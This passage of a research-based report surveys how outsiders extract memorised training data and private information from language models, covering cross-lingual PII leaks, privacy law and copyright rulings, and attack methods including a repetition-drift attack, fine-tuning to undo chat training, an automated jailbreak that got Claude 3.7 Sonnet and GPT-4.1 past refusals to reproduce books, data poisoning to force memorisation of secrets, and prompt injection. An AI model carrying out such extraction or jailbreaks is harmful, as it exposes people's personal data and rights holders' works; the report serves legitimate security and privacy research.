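3. An outsider in any of those countries can get the data out, whatever language they write in.

Only memorised data meets the first of these conditions, which rules out Ms Hall's address if it is only in the shop's order records. The second condition is true of most widely used models, although companies may add different instructions and filters in different markets. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attack works in any language.

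### Recovering English data in other languages

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had memorised contact details from English web pages would reveal them to someone writing in another language. They took passages from Pile-CC, a public collection of web text. Each passage ended just before a Twitter handle, email address or phone number. They gave the model the last 200 tokens of the passage, had it choose the most probable token at every step, and counted a leak only if the output matched the real detail exactly. They then repeated the attack with the passages translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

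The seven models tested have between 1 and 7 billion weights. GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B were trained mainly on English text, and their developer is known to have used Pile-CC. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are multilingual. Neither company has confirmed that it trained on these pages.

The percentages below divide the number of leaks in another language by the number in English for the same model.

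| | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages tested | 9,005 | 4,695 | 3,000 |
| Highest ratio, multilingual models | 91.4% (501 against 548; Llama 3.2 3B, Italian) | 69.2% (227 against 328; Qwen2.5 7B, Spanish) | 28.6% (111 against 388; Llama 3.2 3B, French and Spanish) |
| Lowest ratio, multilingual models | 61.1% (Qwen2.5 7B, German) | 42.5% (Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish) | 3.5% (Qwen2.5 7B, German) |
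| Highest ratio, English-centred models | 45.1% (GPT-Neo 1.3B, French) | 16.7% (GPT-J 6B, French) | 4.2% (GPT-J 6B, Spanish) |

These ratios compare only the number of leaks in each language. Nazare and colleagues describe them as the share of English leaks that also occurred in the other language, but some of the 501 handles leaked in Italian may not be among the 548 leaked in English, in which case fewer than 91.4 per cent of the English leaks recurred. A high ratio also doesn't mean that most of the data leaked. The 548 handles that Llama 3.2 3B leaked in English were only 6 per cent of those tested.

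The result for Twitter handles is the most striking, but guessing may explain part of it. A handle often resembles its owner's name, and Nazare and colleagues note that handles frequently appear beside the matching username. Translation leaves these names in the passage, so a model could guess the handle from them. The study can't distinguish guessing from memorisation because it didn't include a model known never to have seen the pages. The 111 phone numbers are better evidence that data memorised in one language can leak through another, since a model can't work out a phone number from a name.

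Phone numbers were also more exposed in English than the raw counts suggest. Nazare and colleagues write that handles leaked at far higher rates than phone numbers, but they tested three times as many handles. As a share of the passages tested, phone numbers leaked most often in five of the seven models. GPT-J, for example, revealed 16.5 per cent of the phone numbers and 11.3 per cent of the handles. Translation therefore gave the most protection to the data that was usually easiest to extract in English.

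One possible explanation is that the models had seen the same pages in translation. To check, the researchers searched the web for 200 of the translated passages for each type of contact detail. They found no exact copy, and the closest passage scored 47 on a similarity scale, below the 90 they required for a match.

The wording of the passage mattered more than its language. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the passages in English, the models leaked between a quarter and a third as many handles and email addresses as before. Paraphrasing in another language reduced the number to about a tenth of the original. They also compared the values that the multilingual models compute internally while reading a passage. For handles and email addresses, a close translation produced values more like those of the English original than an English paraphrase did, especially in the middle layers.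 They suggest that these layers represent a passage's content similarly across languages, though they acknowledge that similarity alone can't prove this. If they are right, this shared representation might also explain why removing a fact from a model in English can leave it recoverable in Spanish.

The study supports only a limited conclusion about how "global" the harm is. An attacker who writes in a different language from the training text can still recover some of it, and can recover more from multilingual models. But the four languages tested are all European and have plenty of training text, so the results don't show what would happen in Telugu or Swahili. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Earlier work that Nazare and colleagues cite found that larger models memorise more, but commercial systems have more safeguards.

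Those safeguards vary by language too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test in which government AI institutes and offices from several countries put harmful prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Overall, safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but privacy was an exception. The rate of acceptable answers to privacy prompts in English was about 8 per cent lower than in the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent lower for the other.

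This test measured whether the models would help someone invade another person's privacy, not whether they held private data. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The results come from a single run per language, but they are a reason not to assume that a model protects privacy best in English.

### Whether the setting decides what is harmful

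The most developed objection to calling leaks a global harm comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) summarises the theory as holding that privacy depends on whether information moves in line with the norms of the setting, and that people care less about restricting information than about "ensuring that it flows appropriately". If a customer gives a shop her address and the shop gives it to a courier, both transfers are proper. If the shop gives the same address to her former partner, it violates her privacy. On this view the address is neither private nor public in itself, so no list of private facts can be valid everywhere.

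Brown, Lee and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). People share information with particular audiences in mind, but a training set keeps few signs of who those audiences were. Deleting names and numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a story about an illness can identify someone without either. Brown and colleagues also doubt that differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model, is enough, because a secret may appear in many records when friends discuss it. They recommend training models on text that people wrote explicitly for public use.

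A defender of the label can accept nearly all of this. An adversarial outsider has no right to the data, so transferring it to that person breaks the norms of the place it came from, whatever those norms are. The theory can also explain why people everywhere object to leaks while disagreeing about what is private. But the defender must give up the idea that a tester can identify every leak without local knowledge. For example, a tester has to know the norms of Ms Hall's setting to determine that the courier may have her address.

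Gajavalli and colleagues raise a different problem with contextual integrity. Because the theory relies on established norms, a harmful practice may count as acceptable once it has become normal. If everyone came to expect companies to train models on old forum posts, it would be hard to use the theory to explain what was wrong with the practice. Gajavalli and colleagues propose asking instead which harms result from using someone's data.

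In one survey, 400 college and university students gave their views on AI systems that infer personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. The students expected the use of demographic or personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation, though they were much less inclined to call such data private in itself. They expected data about creativity and motivation to cause biased decisions in education but not in hiring. Female, older and non-white students were more worried overall.

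The survey was about inference, not leaks, so it is only indirect evidence. But if students disagree this much about the same data, it is hard to assume that people worldwide would agree about every kind of personal data.

### Information that is already public

A second objection is that much of what outsiders extract was never secret. Nazare and colleagues took their contact details from public web pages, and they accept that the details may still be public, though they did not check. An attacker who already has the 200 tokens before a phone number may well have the page that contains the number.

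Some places deliberately make personal information public. In Sweden, most people's home addresses are public records, so a chatbot that gave out a Swedish customer's address would often reveal only what a neighbour could look up. In the test that Vij and colleagues describe, the Canadian team found that the AI model judging the Cantonese answers treated some information as private even though authorities or organisations had published it on purpose, for awareness or transparency.

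Contextual integrity is a partial reply, because it explains how repeating published information can harm someone when the information is put to a new use. A club may publish its treasurer's phone number so that members can ring about subscriptions, and the treasurer may still object if a chatbot gives the number to someone who asks for the numbers of elderly people living alone. This explanation works for details about people, but not for a model that repeats a company's published opening hours. Feffer and colleagues therefore go too far when they include all training data among the things a model must never reveal.

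### Laws that differ

If marijuana is a local matter because countries regulate it differently, data leakage could be one for the same reason. Vij and colleagues describe how the choice of law changed one test. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

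European and American authorities have reached different positions on memorised text, though they were not always answering the same question. *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, sets out the position on personal data of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The board said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It was responding to developers' argument that a model contains only numbers and so falls outside data protection law. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from it and the likelihood of a user obtaining the data through queries, deliberately or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

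In the EU, an outsider's success at extracting data from a model can help determine whether the model itself is subject to data protection law. The opinion guides national regulators but is not a court judgment.

Copyright cases have depended on similar facts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics and won in the Munich Regional Court in November 2025. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the model contained copies. The court noted that simple requests were enough to obtain the lyrics, and that texts so long and complex could not match by coincidence. It concluded that the model's weights held the lyrics in a fixed form, as the law requires of a copy, even though GEMA could not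 identify which weights stored them.

EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court considered this exception so clearly inapplicable that it saw no need to consult the European Court of Justice. The ruling was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. That day, the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company, in a case about six songs. That judgment was not final either.

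Two American judges ruled for AI developers on training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. He still found that training on the books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. He did not extend that finding to the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and the judge preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025, so no appeals court ruled in the case on whether the training was lawful.

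In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found fair use, mainly because the authors offered too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. The ruling covered only the 13 authors who sued, and it left open their claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies while downloading them.

Neither American judge approved of leaks. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had reproduced their text for users, and the judge wrote that such a claim would have made it a different case. In *Kadrey*, tests designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them, although researchers have recovered much longer passages of other books from language models. The German and American rulings conflict most clearly over copies inside the weights, which helped GEMA win in Munich but did not prevent a finding of fair use in *Bartz*.

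Legal differences between countries can't alone settle whether a harm is global. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, notes that how dangerous even help with weapons or cyberattacks is can depend on local rules and institutions. The same answer about a pathogen may be more useful to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. If every such difference made a harm local, hardly any harms would count as global. Law is more relevant when it determines whether there is a victim at all, as it often does with copyright.

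### Personal data, secrets and copyrighted text

If "global" means that people everywhere recognise the harm, passwords and other credentials fit the label best. Anyone can see what a stranger could do with a working password, and nobody publishes live passwords for the sake of transparency. The harm from leaking other secrets is less clear. *Risk Cards* points out that revealing a hidden prompt does damage only if the prompt is the real one and reaches someone who knows how to exploit it.

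Leaking personal data is a global harm in many cases but not all. A stranger's access to someone's medical file is likely to alarm people in any country, while the harm from a leaked home address or religious affiliation depends heavily on where the person lives and who is looking for them. A red team can often confirm such a leak from a record, but may need local advice to judge how serious it is.

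The case for classing leakage as a global harm is weakest for copyrighted text. Nearly every country protects such text, but a reader can't tell from a passage alone whether the output infringes anyone's rights. That depends on who owns the text, what they have licensed and which exceptions apply. Some countries protect a book for 50 years after the author's death and others for 70, so the same output may be lawful in one country and an infringement in another.

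If "global" means that the leak is present wherever people use the model, the order changes and copyrighted text fits the term best. Models are more likely to memorise popular lyrics and famous books than a password in one company's files, because the web has many copies of the lyrics and books.

A single label for all data leakage hides these differences. Labelling each case separately, as Aakanksha and colleagues do, would suit leaks better, since "personal data" includes both the address of a woman hiding from a former partner and the phone number a plumber paints on his van.

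## How can an outsider recover training data from a model?

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes memorised text harder to extract, but much of that text stays in the weights.

### Why models memorise some texts and not others

In the standard account, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a model completes more of its training text when that text occurred more often in the training set, when the model is larger, and when the prompt contains more of the preceding words.

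Repetition matters because training raises the probability of a passage's tokens a little each time the passage comes up. A larger model has more weights in which to store details that the general patterns of language don't predict. A longer prompt narrows down which document to continue. For example, thousands of letters contain "please call me on", each followed by a different number, but perhaps only one has the same 40 words before that phrase.

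Books show the effect of repetition. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 81 copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They recovered a larger share of the text from books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. The share recovered from each book was also nearly the same for all three models, with correlations of at least 0.90, although they came from different companies. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data.

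People quote popular books widely online, so a model could memorise long passages even if its developer never trained it on a full copy. Liu and colleagues think some developers did use full copies. They found 80 of the 81 books in pirated collections, and about 90 per cent of the recovered passages longer than 150 words did not appear word for word in two large collections of web text. However, only about 13 per cent of those passages were missing when the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, so web pages could account for most of the passages.

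Repeating similar text can also increase memorisation. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model was much more likely to memorise an example from its later training if similar examples had appeared earlier, or if the data contained several versions of the same problem.

Size is a less reliable guide to how much training data a model will leak when the models come from different developers. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) prompted nine models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had produced a billion tokens. They counted the tokens that belonged to 50-token sequences found word for word in a 9-terabyte collection of web text. In the Pythia family, these tokens made up 0.45 per cent of the output for a model with 1.4 billion weights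 and 0.55 per cent for one with 6.9 billion. But the share was 1.44 per cent for a RedPajama model with 7 billion weights and 0.12 per cent for Falcon, which has 40 billion. These models had different training sets, and the collection may have covered some of those sets better than others.

### Continuing a known opening

The simplest attack is to give the model the opening of a document and see whether it outputs the rest. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) of a 100-token passage from known training text, and counts a success if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

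To recover a document, the attacker needs part of it and a model that continues whatever text it receives. Models with downloadable weights often do this if they have had no chat training. Commercial chatbots usually don't, because the service puts the user's message into a conversation format and the developer has trained the model to reply. If a user enters half a sentence from a contract, a chatbot is more likely to respond with a question about what the user wants than with the rest of the sentence.

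Longer passages are harder to recover exactly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce 50 tokens without an error about 61 per cent of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 tries. Attackers therefore request a long text in pieces, and each piece becomes part of the prompt for the next.

Someone who has the weights can also use beam search, which keeps several possible continuations at each step and pursues the most probable ones. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier researchers used this method on Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, starting from a short piece of the book.

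### Generating text in bulk and ranking it

An attacker who has none of the text of the training documents can generate a large amount of text with the model and search it for memorised passages. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021).

The difficulty is telling memorised passages from invented ones. A model usually gives high probabilities to text it has memorised, but also to trivial text, such as one word repeated a hundred times. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the probability GPT-2 gave a passage with the probabilities other models gave it, and with how far a compression program could shrink it. Such a program easily shrinks repetitive text but can do little with a list of names and phone numbers. If GPT-2 gives such a list a high probability, it has probably memorised it. According to Nasr and colleagues,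 Carlini's team confirmed about 600 training passages by hand.

This ranking is a form of membership inference. It works best with token probabilities, which commercial services often don't return.

Nasr and colleagues replaced the ranking with an automatic search of their web collection. Their billion-token runs produced between about 109,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model. They estimate that further prompting would recover at least 16.7 million from LLaMA, the largest model they tested. But this search helps a tester more than an attacker, because it can only confirm text that is already in a public collection. An attacker still needs the ranking or outside knowledge about the victim to recognise a private record.

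The same prompts recovered very little from a chatbot. When Nasr and colleagues tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it generated matched the collection. For a related OpenAI model without chat training, the share was at least 0.85 per cent. Either the chat model had memorised much less, or its training stopped it from reproducing what it had memorised.

### Undoing a chat model's training

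Nasr and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat training was hiding memorised text. When they gave the model a repetitive task with no natural end, it sometimes drifted after a while into unrelated text, a small part of which it had memorised. They recovered 27,171 different training passages with $200 worth of queries. The longest passage had more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service.

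This attack required only ordinary access to the programming interface. It also exposed contact details. An automated detector found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5 per cent). The detector makes mistakes, and the count may include company switchboards as well as private numbers.

The attack worked much better on some models than others, and it failed against GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted from the task in 44 per cent of 3,750 outputs, but the researchers traced the recovered text to only 23 training documents. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer works, although other inputs may still cause a model to drift.

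A second attack used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples in which the user supplied the first few tokens of a passage and the model supplied the whole passage. This taught the model to continue text again instead of replying to it, and cost about $3. They did the same with GPT-4, for which they had special research access, and with Llama 2 Chat. They ran the experiment once with ordinary web documents and once with passages that the first attack had extracted. The figures below are the percentages of output tokens that matched the web collection, excluding text from the fine-tuning examples.

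| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on web documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Llama 2 without chat training scored 4.11 per cent, so fine-tuning brought back only part of what that model could reproduce.

Fine-tuning also lets an attacker try to recover a particular document. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a passage that they knew GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised, the fine-tuned model produced the exact next 50 tokens more than 75 per cent of the time. For excerpts from published books, it did so about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't know which of these excerpts OpenAI had used in training, so the rate for the excerpts that were used may be higher.

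The fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher extraction rate than the drifting model, but it produced phone numbers or email addresses in only three outputs, far fewer than the drifting model did. The total amount of text that an attack recovers may therefore be a poor measure of how many contact details it exposes.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recover whole books from commercial models without fine-tuning them. From mid-August to mid-September 2025, they attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through their customer APIs. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because earlier work had shown that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily.

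In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model the start of a book's opening passage and told it to continue exactly as in the original. They went on to the second phase only if the response contained an unbroken run of correct words at least 60 per cent as long as the rest of the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that resubmits a request with random variations, up to 10,000 times, until one succeeds.

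In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so any further correct text had to come from the model. They stopped when the model refused or signalled the end of the book, when the service returned an error, or when they reached their request limit.

The measure of success was near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long, almost exact passages. A program first finds runs of matching words. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps don't count.

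Suppose a model reproduces 60 words correctly, gets five wrong and then reproduces another 55 correctly. The program joins the two runs and counts 115 words. It ignores an isolated run of 90 correct words. This makes the measure conservative, because a model is very unlikely to produce 100 almost exact words of a particular novel by chance.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

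| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but recall was 10 per cent or less in most of the experiments. The first phase failed with all four models for *The Duchess War* and for a novel published on 31 July 2025, which was included as a control because the developers had finished collecting training data before it came out. The control result supports the view that the models were reproducing training text.

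A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the original figure understated what GPT-4.1 had memorised. However, this method also required them to supply more of the book.

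The table can't show which model had memorised the most, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model to increase the amount recovered, and mainly reported the best run. They warn against using the results to rank the models. The books were also poor stand-ins for private records, because their popularity made them unusually easy to memorise. The method is impractical for obtaining a novel, since $120 is far more than the price of a copy.

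The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. All four companies have since released newer models, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

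### Books from plot summaries

Ahmed and colleagues needed the first lines of each book. Liu and colleagues recovered books without putting any of the books' text in the prompt, but they had to fine-tune the models first. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each excerpt, and fine-tuned the three models to turn the summaries back into excerpts. In the main test, they fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami and then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors.

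After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs covered 92 per cent of the words in the children's novel *Coraline*. This measure is much more lenient than near-verbatim recall because it counts runs of as few as five matching words and combines 100 outputs for each excerpt, although it excludes phrases already in the summary. Coverage averaged 49 per cent for the other authors' books, but about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7 per cent, and its longest run was 26 words.

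The result for *Coraline* holds under a stricter test, in which runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of the book. However, Liu and colleagues wrote their summaries from the books. An attacker without the book would need to rely on published summaries, which rarely describe each passage of a few hundred words.

The fine-tuning data can also come from books that are out of copyright. When extracting *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories hardly worked at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the pre-training data. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data, and training on them again seems to make other memorised text easier to extract.

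The clearest evidence that chat training hides memorised text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released its weights from both before and after that training. The model's outputs covered up to 92 per cent of a test book before chat training, and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning on Murakami's work raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent, although the fine-tuning data included none of the test books.

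### Data used in post-training

Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning it on written answers. Companies often create their own post-training examples, which give their models an advantage over competing models.

Barbero and colleagues found a simple way to recover post-training examples from models with downloadable weights. In post-training, developers use special markers to show where each participant's turn begins. These markers usually don't appear in earlier training, so the model associates them with post-training data. Someone who runs the model privately can supply only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then writes the user's message, and often an answer too.

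The researchers generated a million texts in this way from OLMo 2 13B, whose developer has published the training data. They compared each text with the 939,000 examples used for fine-tuning. They found almost no matches when they compared the texts character by character. They found at least ten times as many when they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

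In one case, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question, its answer and a garbled explanation, but changed most of the wrong options. The character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding model gave 0.99.

A model that has learned to write school arithmetic questions will sometimes produce one that resembles a training example without having memorised it. A high similarity score alone therefore doesn't prove memorisation, although the garbled explanation is hard to account for without it. The score is also useful only for data whose value lies in its general content, because a phone number with one wrong digit is worthless to an attacker.

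The difference between memorising and imitating may not matter to a competitor. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of the generated examples. On most of eight standard tests, it performed about as well as a model trained on the original data. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 50 per cent, while the other model scored 66.

The researchers also recovered exact questions used in reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. In the model they studied, the probability the model assigned to some questions rose from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000 after this training. The recovery surprised them because the reward depends on the answer and does not directly train the model to reproduce the question.

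The attack doesn't transfer directly to commercial chatbots, because the service adds the markers and the user can't control them. An attacker would have to imitate the markers in an ordinary message, which Barbero and colleagues did not test.

### Planting data in the training set

An outsider who can add data to the training set can set up a leak before the model is trained. Studies that Wang and Luan cite had already shown that planting data, known as poisoning, can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) go further and make a model memorise a record that the attacker has never seen.

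Suppose a company trains a model on its staff records. An attacker knows the layout of the records but doesn't know a particular employee's social security number. The attack uses decoy records with the same layout and random numbers, and makes the decoy numbers less probable to the model so that the real one stands out. Normal training on the decoys would make many numbers plausible.

Training works by reducing the loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. In the most direct version of the attack, the attacker changes what the training program tries to reduce:

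total loss = loss on the genuine records − α × loss on the decoys

The parameter α sets the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, the program can reduce the total by making the decoys less probable or the genuine records more probable. The model can do both by memorising the genuine number as an exception. Once the company releases the model, the attacker gives it the text that comes before the number and lets it complete the rest.

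Someone who can change the training program is usually an insider. Federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, is an exception because each participant controls its own part of the training.

A third version suits an outsider better because it requires only the ability to contribute training data. The attacker puts a short string of tokens before each decoy record. The string is computed so that ordinary training on the decoy changes the weights in roughly the way the altered loss would. To compute the string, the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target.

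Al Mamun and colleagues extracted up to 100 per cent of the secrets from language models when they controlled the training program, and up to 86 per cent when they could only plant data. Controlling the program let them raise the probability of the secret from between 0.01 and 0.04 to between 0.7 and 0.92. Differential privacy stopped the models from generating the secrets, but the researchers could still infer them by another method.

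An attacker could plausibly plant data when a developer trains on web pages or users' conversations. But the attacker must know the text around the secret and the type of model, and the developer must train on both the decoys and the real record. Al Mamun and colleagues formally define decoys as values close to the secret, which an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't choose on purpose. But their example uses random values, most of which would differ from a real social security number in nearly every digit. If the high success rates depend on close decoys, an outsider would succeed less often.

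### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate text from left to right, so an attacker starts with the opening of a document. A diffusion language model starts with text in which some or all tokens are blank and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so it can use the words after a blank as well as those before it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested how the position of the revealed text affects extraction from two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 text sequences, then gave them 50 tokens from each of a set of 100-token passages in that data. When they revealed the first 50 tokens, LLaDA reproduced the rest exactly for 0.18 per cent of passages. When they revealed the first 25 and the last 25, it did so for 0.41 per cent. Both rates are low, but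 an attack that uses only the openings of passages would miss more than half of those recovered by the second method.

The risk is much greater if the attacker has a redacted copy of the training data, such as court documents with the names and numbers blacked out. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the models on 10,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company, then blanked out the email addresses and phone numbers. LLaDA restored 40.5 per cent of the addresses and 28.9 per cent of the numbers exactly. Before fine-tuning, it had restored only 1.4 and 0.3 per cent, so most of the recovered details came from memorisation rather than guessing.

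Diffusion models do not necessarily leak more training data than ordinary language models. After similar fine-tuning, and given only the text before each email address, Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9 per cent of the addresses, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, recovered 16.3 per cent. Llama 2 can't fill a gap directly, but an attacker can have it generate 16 candidates and keep the one that best fits the text on both sides. This raised its recovery rate to 49.9 per cent, higher than LLaDA's best result.

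Wang and Asokan also recovered users' prompts from the models' answers. After fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and answers, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4 per cent of the prompts word for word from the answers alone. Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer could therefore reveal the prompt that produced it, if the developer has trained the model on that conversation.

All these attacks require control over which tokens are blank, and anyone who downloads the weights has that control. The experiments measure leakage of data that the researchers added themselves in five passes of fine-tuning. The developers of LLaDA and Dream haven't published their original training data, so leakage from pre-training may be quite different.

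### Genomic models

Genomic models treat DNA as text written in four letters, one for each type of base. Some can continue a short stretch of DNA for thousands of bases. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these, Evo 2 7B, using DNA from plasmids and viruses that infect bacteria.

Ranking outputs by the model's confidence works badly on DNA, because genomes contain long repetitive stretches that are easy to predict. Researchers took the model's most confident output from each of 27 test runs. None of the 27 matched the training data over a long stretch, and 26 were too repetitive or simple. The model tended to be less confident than usual in the outputs that did match.

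Mao and colleagues had the model continue the same opening up to 30 times, generating 5,000 bases each time. If at least eight outputs were almost identical, they treated the group as a possible training sequence. This method requires many queries but no access to the model's probabilities or weights.

In 304 runs the researchers found 888 such groups, of which 85, or 9.6 per cent, matched at least 500 bases of training data. Each run used 300 openings, so the attack produced about one match for every 1,070 openings. They checked the outputs against only part of the training data, so they may have missed some matches.

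Lengthening the prompt had a less simple effect than in earlier work on text. Prompts of 500 bases led to 60 matches, compared with 25 for prompts of 300 bases, but nearly all the extra matches were shorter than 1,000 bases. The 500-base prompts led to 23 matches above that length, and the 300-base prompts led to 22.

Agreement between outputs doesn't prove memorisation, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA and the model might have learned what a whole family of viruses has in common. Mao and colleagues initially found 85 matches. After they removed repetitive sequences and those that matched several training records, 22 were left, from 14 separate regions of DNA. They then excluded matches that closely resembled other sequences in the collection they had drawn the openings from. Eleven remained with the limit set at 99 per cent similarity, and only four, from two regions,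 at 98 per cent. The evidence that the model memorised particular sequences is therefore much weaker than the initial count suggests.

The experiment exposed no private data, since the sequences came from viruses and plasmids and were already public. A model trained on patients' genomes would be a more serious concern. But people share almost all of their DNA, so most of a recovered human sequence would match nearly anyone, and an attacker would need the rare variants to identify a patient.

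## How can an outsider obtain private data from a model in use?

A model in use can leak private data that it didn't memorise in training, because software places that data word for word in the model's context. To get it, an outsider has to influence the running system and then receive something the system sends out, such as an answer or a request to a web server.

### One sequence for instructions and data

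The online shop's instructions, a customer's question and her order record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The markers that show where each part begins are also tokens. The model has learned from training examples to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, but nothing enforces this, and any token in the context can change the probability of the next one.

Ordinary software avoids the problem by keeping commands and data apart. When someone searches a shop's website, a well-written program sends the database a fixed command and passes the search term separately, so the database never runs it as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that prompts are free-form language, so a program can't check them as strictly as it can check a date or an order number. The UK's National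 Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can the equivalent attack on databases.

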